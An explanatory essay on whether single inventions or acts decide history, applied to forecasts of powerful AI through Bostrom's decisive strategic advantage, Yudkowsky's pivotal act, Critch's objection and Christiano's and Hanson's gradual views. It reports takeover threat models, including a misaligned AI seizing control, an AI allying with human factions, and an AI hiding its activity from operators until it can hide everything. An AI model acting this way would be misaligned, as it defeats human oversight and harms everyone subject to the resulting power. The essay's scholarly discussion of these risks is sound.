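# Do single inventions or single interventions decide history? The historical record and the transition to powerful AI

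## What it means for an invention or an act to be decisive

Historians and economists have long argued over whether single inventions decide the course of history, or whether the effects credited to one machine really come from many machines and the societies that adopted them. The argument has recently become relevant to planning for powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, including building better AI. Some of the people who plan for it expect one project, technology or deliberate act to settle everything that follows. Others doubt that anything so small has ever decided history, and expect AI to arrive through a long series of systems, each only somewhat better than the last.

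The claim that inventions decide history is at least four centuries old. In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote in the *Novum Organum* that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the state of the whole world, in letters, in war and in navigation, and that "no empire, sect, or star, appears to have exercised a greater power" over human affairs. (Many English readers know the compass in this passage as "the magnet", from Spedding's translation of 1858. The Latin, which the quotation archive WIST prints with five English versions, has *acus nautica*, the sailor's needle.)

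Bacon compared inventions with conquests and creeds by the size of their consequences. He did not ask whether Europe would have found another way to mass-produce books, or whether anyone could have changed how the press was used while it was new. He noted that the origins of printing, gunpowder and the compass were obscure, which suggests that few people at the time saw a reason to act.

### Three claims in one word

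People who call an invention "pivotal" may mean any of three things. They may mean that it had a large effect, making life after it spread very different from life before. They may mean that it was indispensable because nothing else could have done nearly the same work at a bearable cost. Or they may mean that someone could have changed the outcome by acting at the right moment, for example by withholding the invention, funding it a year earlier, or giving it to different people.

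In an imaginary dry valley with two towns, an engineer builds a pump that doubles the harvest within ten years. The effect is large, but another workshop had a different pump ready the same spring that was just as good and cheap. With two eager sellers and every farmer buying, no one person could have kept pumps out of the valley. A dyer there finds a salt that is the only substance able to fix one shade of red in wool. The salt is indispensable to red shawls, but the shawl trade is too small to change the valley's fortunes. A generation before the pumps, a mason drew up plans for a covered cistern that nobody ever built. A clay-lined pit would have held water nearly as well. A modest loan in the autumn before the worst drought on record would have paid for either, and the families of the lower town would not have left for good. The cistern had no effect and had a ready substitute, but for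 a few weeks the lender could have decided the town's future.

Each claim rests on a different comparison. Judging an invention's effect means comparing the world after it with the world before it. Judging whether it was indispensable means comparing the actual world with one in which nobody made it. Judging whether someone could have changed the outcome means comparing two worlds that may both contain the invention and differ only in what some person did about it. An invention is pivotal in the strict sense if, without it, later history would have gone very differently for a long time. That requires a large effect and no good substitute, but it does not require that anyone had a choice to make.

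### Counterfactuals, diffusion and leverage

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the invention or act. Nobody can observe it, so people look for a substitute, often a place that lacked the invention or act. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner repeated a warning from S. C. Gilfillan, a writer on the sociology of invention. Gilfillan challenged engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into office work by pointing out that Japan also had women in its offices, with practically no help from typewriters. The comparison is loose, since Japanese firms could have copied a kind of office that typewriters had helped create elsewhere. Still, it shows how quickly a confident causal claim weakens when someone asks what happened without the machine.

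The answer also depends on what one removes. Without the engineer in the valley, the harvest still doubles with the other workshop's pump, but it would not double without any sort of pump. Similarly, James Watt may have been replaceable and his engine nearly so, while steam power in general may not have been replaceable at all. Where several inventors are close to the same result, removing one delays that result, and someone then has to judge how long a delay counts as a different history. A few months would hardly matter to the spread of a crop but could matter a great deal in a war.

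Much of the argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, which have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long waves of technical change, argued in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate that even these never worked alone. Electricity, for example, needed cheap steel for electrical equipment and long-distance cables. Perez concludes that no single technology, however powerful, can sustain a long upsurge of development. She places AI within the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, much as plastics arrived midway through the age of mass production. Her argument shows that one invention was not sufficient, but it may still have been necessary. Electrification may have needed steel, and the economy of 1920 may have needed both.

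An invention also has to reach people before it can change much. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, sectors and countries, takes time. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) follows 31 technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. It estimates that the lag before a country adopts a new technology has fallen from about 50 years before 1950 to about 15 years after 2000. Even after adoption, developing economies use these technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. An invention may therefore have its effect decades after it is made, and people may have all of that time to influence the effect.

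The term "leverage point" comes from the systems analyst Donella Meadows, whose 1999 essay *Leverage Points* describes places in a complex system, such as a company, a city or an economy, where a small shift in one thing can produce large changes everywhere. Meadows ranked twelve kinds. Numbers such as taxes and subsidies, which people argue about most, came at the bottom, and the goals of a system and the shared beliefs behind it came near the top. She warned that people who know a system well often sense where its leverage lies but push in the wrong direction, and that the stronger the leverage point, the harder the system resists change there. Meadows wrote mainly about places, but timing matters as much in the debate over AI, so here a leverage point means a place and time at which a small action makes a large and lasting difference to the outcome. By this definition, the loan in the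 valley was a leverage point in October but no longer one by spring.

### Technological determinism

The belief in decisive inventions often rests on a broader doctrine, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops largely by its own logic and that a society's technology largely determines its social order. Karl Marx gave the doctrine its best-known slogan, that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner divided the slogan into two claims and defended a cautious form of each. The first is that the technology of production advances in a fixed sequence. As evidence, Heilbroner pointed to inventors who make the same discovery at about the same time and to the rarity of leaps (nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700). Many scientists were also willing, as Heilbroner supposed, to predict in general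 terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead, although some past predictions had been ludicrous. Heilbroner explained the sequence by arguing that people cannot build what they do not understand, and that a machine needs other industries able to make its parts. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy, and even Watt and his partner Boulton, who knew far more, struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder. The second claim is that machines determine how people work. A steam-mill needs its workers on one site, on one timetable and under managers, while a craftsman's workshop does not. But the Soviet Union ran much the same factories without capitalists, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been nearer the truth in writing that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

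The standard objection is that society shapes technology at least as much as technology shapes society. In Heilbroner's example, manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and again independently in England, but it didn't catch on in either country because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labor was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. Bacon's three inventions also support the objection, since China had all of them centuries before Bacon wrote and did not go through Europe's upheavals. Heilbroner conceded much of the objection and settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". In this view, technology and society act on each other, and technology's influence is strongest in market economies that have few means of controlling it.

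*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article among thirteen essays on the question, which is still open. It matters for AI because technological determinism in one respect counts against the idea of a single decisive act. If technology follows a fixed path and several people arrive at each step together, then technology may shape history a great deal even though no inventor, company or government decides anything. A well-timed act can change the outcome only if the path is not fixed at that point. Belief in determinism has effects whether or not the doctrine is true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people think it does and act on that belief.

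### Smooth, fast and concentrated

Forecasts of the transition to powerful AI similarly blur at least three separate properties. A transition is smooth if AI's abilities keep to their earlier trend, without a sudden jump far above it. It is fast if little calendar time passes between AI that is useful enough to transform the economy and AI that outdoes people at nearly everything. It is concentrated if a few companies or governments end up with most of the resulting power and wealth. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, treats these as separate dimensions, which it calls continuity, speed and polarity ("takeoff" is the field's term for the period in which AI becomes dramatically more powerful).

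The term "slow takeoff", which the AI researcher Paul Christiano popularized, for years blurred the difference between smooth and slow. Researchers used it to mean that they expected no sudden jump, but *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that newcomers, including policymakers, take it to mean they have more time. The essay suggests that a smooth transition may, if anything, leave less time, because developers would use each generation of AI to help build the next from early on, whereas a sudden jump implies that they made little use of AI in their research until near the end. A commenter on the essay gives an example. Suppose that ever larger training runs lead all the way to superintelligence, which takes 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations, and that AI first becomes transformative at 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Both might be a long way off, but the second figure is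 almost a third of the first, so a developer could cross the gap in about a year while progress stayed smooth.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a 2023 essay, compares continuous but rapid change to the face of Mount Everest, which has no breaks but is too steep to ski down safely. The essay reports a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Since then, at least one measured trend has become steeper. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR's own figure in November 2026, a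 doubling roughly every 3.6 months, implies about the same rate.

Steep growth also widens the distance between competitors, even if none of them makes a leap. If a measure grows by a factor of *g* each year, a developer who runs *L* years behind the leader trails by a factor of *g<sup>L</sup>*. A six-month delay is a factor of about 1.7 when growth is threefold a year and about 3.2 when it is tenfold. Smooth growth can therefore leave competitors far apart, although this arithmetic doesn't show how much control the leader would have, since a model that can handle tasks three times as long does not make its owner three times as powerful. CeSIA describes a route to concentration that depends on smooth progress. If more computing power reliably produces more ability, a developer with a large enough lead in computing power can count on keeping it, and can use the better systems to attract money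 and improve the next ones. CeSIA also expects speed and concentration to go together somewhat, because a slow transition gives rivals time to catch up.

They need not go together, though. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) find that when AI speeds up its own development, the spread of power depends on which part of the work AI has taken over. If AI improves only software, power probably gathers in one country or company. The version on Forethought's website names the owners of the chips and the algorithms as the beneficiaries. If AI also improves chip technology, the countries that supply the semiconductor industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, gain a share. If it takes over the whole chain, including the factories, power spreads more widely still across the industrial base, and China and the Gulf states may play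 a large part. That last route might start gradually and still become very fast, without power being especially concentrated. These are projections of a process nobody has yet seen run its course, but they are enough to show that a transition can be smooth, fast and concentrated at once, and that knowing whether it has one of these properties does not tell us whether it has the others.

There are three views on these questions. The first is that a single project or act could settle the outcome. The leading project might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, or someone might use advanced AI for a "pivotal act" that ends the danger from every other AI project. The second is that change comes from many small advances and their slow adoption, as it did with earlier technologies, so no one invention determines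 what follows and no one can steer the whole course of events by acting at a single moment. The third is that progress can be as gradual as the historical record suggests and still leave one actor in control, because even without a dramatic breakthrough, a modest lead may grow and early choices may become too hard to undo.

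## The view that one project or one act could settle the outcome

Governments and investors often talk about AI as a race whose winner will stay ahead for good. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls this belief "AI monotheism" and says it underlies much of the discussion of AI and national security, as well as the valuations of AI companies. On this view, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people do, will keep that lead forever, unless the AI turns out to have its own aims and kills everyone. The best-known argument for a lasting lead is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

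### How a lead could turn into control

In his fifth chapter, Bostrom considers whether a single AI project could come to dictate the future. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, went through the chapter step by step for an online reading group. The argument starts with the technological races Bostrom looked at, in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A lead of that size seldom matters much, because the follower soon has the same technology.

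AI might be different because it can help with AI research. If each system helps build a better one, which then helps more, progress speeds up. This process is called recursive self-improvement. A rival that starts it before the leader reaches superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly everything) could still be far behind when the leader gets there.

Suppose, as a toy model, that a project's ability grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current ability. Its ability is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the time left until the growth curve turns vertical, and a leader *L* months ahead of a rival on the same curve is 1 + *L*/*r* times as strong. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.5 times as strong with a year to go, 7 times with a month to go and about 27 times with a week to go. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. No real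 curve turns vertical, and one that flattened early would leave the leader with a much smaller advantage. The rival is also never more than six months behind, so a leader that does nothing with its advantage will, half a year later, face an AI as strong as its own is now.

Bostrom next argues that a large enough gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage. How large it must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom also lists things other than speed that affect the gap, including how quickly ideas leak, whether governments seize the gains, and whether AI can solve the old problem of keeping subordinates loyal.

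If the leader then uses its advantage, the result is what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can suppress any threat to its supremacy. A leader with the means might not try, as the United States did not try to rule the world during its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because it might be less averse to risk. As a member of the reading group noted, a government offered even odds of hegemony or destruction would probably decline, whereas an AI without that aversion might accept.

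Alongside the summary, Grace printed an economic objection by Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least a country or a wartime alliance, because a technology is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it. A small group with a better technology therefore tends to sell or lease it. If the group keeps the technology to itself, it still does less research than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's small size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

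One reader replied that a project seeking control would not need to outproduce anyone, because it could steal what it needed or concentrate on overpowering armies. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. He did accept one way that a small company could become dominant. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered in the world, and nobody had foreseen the change, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

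Another reader brought up the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others answered that the victories were due in large part to disease, and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the scenario *AI 2027*, added years afterwards that an AI could find local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. That is a fair reply, but it makes the outcome depend on the factions as well as on the AI.

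Most of the disagreement is about speed. Grace observed that people who doubt that one project will dictate the future often reject an earlier claim in the book, that a project could plausibly overtake the whole world in less than a month. If the change takes much longer, sharing an advance is usually more useful than hoarding it. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might reasonably have thought it could well speed up all later progress, but would probably still have been wrong to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

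### An act that stops everyone else

Bostrom argued that the leading project might be able to take control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that it would have to do something nearly as drastic even if it did not want to rule. *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 essay, starts with alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that its makers can live with. Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people were not on course to achieve even this, mainly because alignment has to work the first time. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure with an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

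Yudkowsky argued that even if one group built an aligned AI, other groups could still destroy the world. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he estimated that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five others could too, followed by groups with less and less computing power. If the biggest developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. An aligned AI too weak to do any harm would not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky compared it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but will not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that the first group with an AI both aligned and powerful must use it for a pivotal act before the others catch up.

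His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that developers use to train AI. He called it a slight overestimate of the power required and said he did not advocate it. He wrote that all the pivotal acts he knew of were outside what people could respectably propose in public.

Yudkowsky argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would settle the outcome but that a harmless AI could carry out. He reasoned that if a harmless AI could do the job, people could probably do it now, and they cannot, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. In his view, an act beyond human reach requires an AI that can work out things people could not, and such an AI is dangerous. The group attempting the act could not practice, either, since others would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's chips. The argument is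 not conclusive, because an AI might be harmless and still much better than people at something useful, such as detecting secret data centers or checking compliance with a treaty. Yudkowsky's case that no such AI would be enough rests largely on people having looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one.

### Nuclear piles, apes and slightly worse versions

Both arguments are much stronger if AI makes a sudden jump, because the leader then has something that its nearest rivals cannot come close to matching. Yudkowsky expects a jump because he thinks that intelligence has thresholds. He compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds, but if each causes 1.001 more, it grows by about the same factor. Two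 nearly identical piles of uranium can therefore behave in opposite ways. Yudkowsky thinks the same could be true of two AI systems, one slightly too poor at improving itself to keep the process going and the other slightly better.

His other main example is the step from apes to humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He argues that because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, a modest change in design must have been enough to produce this difference. Evolution selected human brains for chipping flint axes and outwitting other people, yet those brains could also build nuclear power plants. He adds that some thresholds lie outside the AI. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait to act until it could hide everything.

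Christiano had argued the opposite in a 2018 essay, and the two men debated it in an online chat in September 2021. Christiano held that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to make and somebody makes it first. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half that sum six months earlier, trained a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and made a fortune. He thought the comparison with apes was misleading because evolution had never selected them for usefulness, so large improvements in usefulness were easy to make. AI developers try very hard to make their systems useful and would already have made those improvements. He therefore made a testable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

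Christiano's gradual path was still fast. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, then after three, and so on. Taken literally, all the doublings in that series fit inside a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about what the world would look like beforehand, especially whether many people would already own powerful AI and have seen what it could do.

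Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions of a technology would come first but denied that they had to matter. A nearly critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the first critical one, and nobody had a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended, because regulations and habit would keep early AI out of most of the economy. In his view, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval and manufacture take months, but an AI able to end the world would not wait for approval.

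Bitcoin is a poor example because people tend to adopt the currency that others already use, so its share of transactions is weak evidence of how much better its design was. Christiano's rule is also limited, since it covers only things that many people are already trying hard to build, and nobody can be sure beforehand that the last ingredient of general intelligence is one of them. A single laboratory might stumble on it while the others spend their money elsewhere.

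Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted very little about what would happen before the end, and offered to bet on events up to 2025. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, to speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. That is close to what followed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help them write code, and an estimate by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. Yudkowsky had allowed for useful forerunners, so this does not refute him, but Christiano had said what they would look like. Christiano had also agreed that he would be wrong if 2025 brought a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery around the sun), though not if things merely felt crazy. His forecast about world output is still open.

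### Critch's objection and the replies

People can expect a sudden jump and still think the pivotal act is a bad plan. In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, which argues against the idea that a company with safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. By force he meant hacking, tiny robots that wreck chips, automated media campaigns, or threats of any of these. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated the idea and others who only seemed to be joking. He was relieved that the successful laboratories did not appear to share it.

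Critch thought that the plan would do damage years before anyone could carry it out. A company that adopted it would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and they would get on badly with outsiders. As the staff grew, employees would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressed to use it before a competitor could stop them. Some employees would leave and talk, and rival companies would learn that this one was prepared to break into their property. Those rivals would fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks. These are predictions about how people behave, and Critch offered no case histories to support them. Still, it is hard to see how a company could recruit for such a project over several years and keep its rivals from finding out.

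He also rejected the logic. People had often given him the same argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause extinction eventually.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

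Critch accepted the first step, and would accept the second if it said that "the world" rather than "the group" allowed other projects to continue. The third does not follow, because somebody else might stop those projects. Well before AGI, a company will probably have surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential, skeptical outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. Critch was even willing for humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he did not want AGI companies to plan this. In the LessWrong discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he named a second fallacy, which is to judge the act as if it came out of nowhere and leave out the harm done by years of intending it.

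John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered there with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations, but had not banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to regulate, because anyone can picture a plague and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research. He also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing its chances of success with those of the alternative. He believed that a group aiming to act alone was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for the reactions of others, but he gave no calculation. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea of humanity as a whole building an emergency switch sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He invited Critch to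 get gain-of-function research banned first, since that ought to be vastly simpler.

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but he thought a well-meaning group that found itself able to commit one should probably do so. The group's success would be evidence that others were close behind and that regulation had failed. Alexander did not think this norm would make racing worse, since people who wanted to seize power would ignore it anyway, and well-meaning groups should be equally happy to see any of them get there first.

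Another commenter asked what the group would do after melting the chips, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more warlike mood. To make the act last, the group would need to be able to defeat all the world's armies and then either govern or control those who did. This is a serious difficulty for the pivotal act, which was supposed to be limited enough for a group that could not completely solve alignment. Making it last would require something close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and an AI that people can trust with it. Defenders suggested AI-written propaganda, or chip-destroying nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate, but only as illustrations.

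One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Critch had conceded the second step. The reader suggested that a safe AI in the lead might protect people in other ways, by deterring attacks or supplying vaccines quickly, and might outgrow its rivals peacefully, but admitted that less cautious projects could overtake it. Another reader wrote that Critch was wrong to see a fallacy in his opponents' reasoning, and that they were just far more pessimistic than he was about persuading the world's institutions to act. That seems right, because adding the premise that no government will act in time closes most of the gap between the second step and the third. Whether that premise is true depends on politics at least as much as on AI.

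### The view in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky still believes that the first superintelligence would settle everything, but he now looks to governments to prevent it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, keeps the argument about the first try. As Adler's review describes that argument, engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time once an AI is that strong. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on the book's companion website, argues that it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody would control the result. It also holds that stopping is possible and "might not even be all that hard" if world leaders recognize the danger.

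In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares open to investors everywhere, including in rival powers. In one version, governments deliberately give a single company a big lead by subsidizing it and limiting its competitors' access to chips, and they allow any one foreign country to hold up to perhaps 20% of it. In another, several companies compete, and none of them can do much good by refusing to build a harmful product that another will sell. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions, but he still expects that the faster AI advances, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the particular people in charge at the time.

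Others think the race is worth winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), expects superintelligence to confer "a decisive economic and military advantage" and wants the democracies to have it before China does. The AI Futures Project is closer to Yudkowsky about where such a race could end. In its scenario *AI 2027*, among the best-known forecasts of a very fast transition, competition between the United States and China speeds up development and could end with a misaligned AI taking over. The project's founder, Kokotajlo, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he thought AGI could arrive by 2029.

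AI Futures Project has dropped the idea of a sudden jump. It expects recursive self-improvement to take off within two to ten years of 2025 and to make AI profoundly more capable, but states that its model contains no discontinuities, only curves that become extremely steep. It also argues that slow adoption elsewhere need not hold AI back, because its scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies already use their own latest models and face little regulation. In one survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week, and in the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers. These figures don't show that governments have handed important decisions to AI or that armed forces have deployed AI weapons. But if the acceleration happens in the companies' own research,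 they could pull far ahead while hospitals, courts and factories are still deciding whether to use older models.

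## The view that many small advances and slow adoption drive change

In the 1980s many managers were waiting for an invention that would make software costs fall as fast as computer prices. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. He did expect a tenfold gain from steady work on many improvements together. He compared this to medicine, where the germ theory of disease ended hopes of a magical cure and left doctors to make slow progress that required a lot of attention to hygiene. People who expect AI to change the world gradually reason in much the same way.

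### Brooks and the coding agents

Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential difficulty lies in working out exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing that design in a programming language and making it run on a particular machine. For example, somebody has to decide what a hospital's scheduling program should do when two nurses swap a holiday shift, which is an essential difficulty that no programming language removes.

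The prediction follows from arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a programmer's time, removing all of it makes the programmer 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. Removing half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. The big successes of the past had all removed accidental difficulty. Most observers credited high-level programming languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, with at least a fivefold gain, but that left less accidental difficulty for the next language to remove.

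Brooks did not think AI would change this. In 1986 its most advanced branch was the expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from specialists. Brooks thought it might help by passing on the best programmers' habits to beginners, but he wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." His prediction seems to have held for the ten years it covered. A comment under benterix's Hacker News post *No Silver Bullet* quotes Brooks telling a panel in 2007 that no tenfold gain had arrived by 1996, and that he doubted any single technique had produced one since.

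Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little help, are a much harder test of Brooks's account. In *The Mythical Agent Month*, McKinney writes that he has basically stopped writing code himself and that agents let people "type" 10 or perhaps 100 times faster. But if that work used to take half his time, even a hundredfold speedup would only about double his output. His experience fits Brooks's account. Accidental difficulty no longer troubles him, but the design work remains, and agents do it unreliably. They also add complexity, and as his projects approached 100,000 lines, they began to struggle with the bloated code they had written. McKinney concedes that these complaints may look quaint in two years.

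*RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figures that its Claude models now write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. That is close to Brooks's factor of ten, but it measures the amount of code, and some of the increase is waste if agents write more code than a program needs. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites research linking AI adoption to both faster software delivery and greater instability. METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% in early 2025. METR (2026) now thinks AI probably speeds them up, but cannot tell by how much because so many refuse to work without it.

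None of this amounts to a tenfold gain in finished, working software. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a defense of Brooks, even doubts that removing all the accidental difficulty left in many mature fields would double productivity. But Brooks's limit holds only if nothing speeds up the essential work. Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, disputes the premise that software has a core no advance in technology could reach. If half the work were accidental, agents could produce a tenfold gain by eliminating that half and making the essential half five times as fast. Brooks himself gave a reason to think they might help with the essential half. He argued that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried some versions, so he counted rapid prototyping as an attack on the essential difficulty. Agents have made prototypes much cheaper to build. Brooks's argument, though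 a good guide to the tools of 1986, is therefore a poor guide to AI that can take part in the design.

He did not present it as a law of technology either. The price and performance of computer hardware had improved a millionfold in 30 years, which he called a faster gain than any other technology had made since civilization began.

### Why small innovations should keep rivals close

The economist Robin Hanson has applied similar reasoning to competition among AI developers. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to happen across the world and not in one project. A small advance gives a team only a small lead, so one team could leap far ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, meaning that most of it came in a few large advances. Research on innovation finds that most of the value usually lies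 in many small advances, and Hanson thinks computer science has followed this pattern.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson says that even big ideas tend to take effect gradually because they usually need many smaller ideas to make them work. He recalls a chart of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, in which the biggest jumps account for only a small part of the improvement. He thinks intelligence is similar, a large collection of tools that are mostly not very general. He also reads the research on human origins as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, which would weaken Yudkowsky's comparison with apes.

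Yudkowsky thought the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence against Hanson's view, because it played better than earlier versions without using human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how common such events are, though two in a row would count for more. He suggested checking whether citations are concentrated on fewer papers in machine learning than in other fields.

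A reader of the blog raised the harder case of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements led to it, and none produced a nuclear explosion by itself, but together they raised the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Hanson had already granted that nuclear weapons were an exception. As with Yudkowsky's uranium piles, the last small step made most of the difference. AI has mostly not developed this way, since companies have found customers for one imperfect model after another. Still, an ability such as running a whole research program without people might be worth little until it is nearly complete.

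Hanson's view also affects when people should prepare for AI. If AI were to appear all at once, at an unpredictable moment two centuries away on average, it would have about a half-percent chance of appearing next year, and people would have reason to prepare now. If it needs a long series of small advances, people will see problems coming, and very early preparation is mostly wasted. Hanson compared such preparation to working on nuclear war in the year 1000. But in 2019 he also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. His claim about small innovations could still be right, but the mistake suggests that a long series of small steps can go by quickly, and that people who watch each one may still misjudge how many are left.

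Like Hanson, AI companies sometimes describe progress in AI as an accumulation of improvements. According to a statement about Claude's development quoted in Willison (2026), "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same computing power, build on one another, and Claude will eventually be able to discover them by itself. But improvements that accumulate inside one company may not reach its competitors, and Hanson's conclusion holds only if they leak out or other teams soon find equally good ones.

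### Constellations, and the countries that use them

Carlota Perez makes the historical case in a Project Syndicate article, where she defines a technological revolution as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations", generally with new products, a new infrastructure and a cheap input that nearly every industry can use. She counts five, starting 40 to 60 years apart: the first Industrial Revolution in the 1770s, then steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computing. An important technology may appear long before the revolution it is known for. Bessemer steel arrived in the 1860s, midway through the railway age, and allowed trains to go faster and farther. It became a basis of the next revolution only after other inventions had made steel cheaper.

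Perez also argues that policy strongly influences how a technological revolution affects people. Mass production began in 1913 with Henry Ford's assembly line, but it reached its full extent in the boom after 1945, helped by the welfare state and the postwar monetary system. Those policy choices were important, but many governments made them over many years, and no single act decided the outcome.

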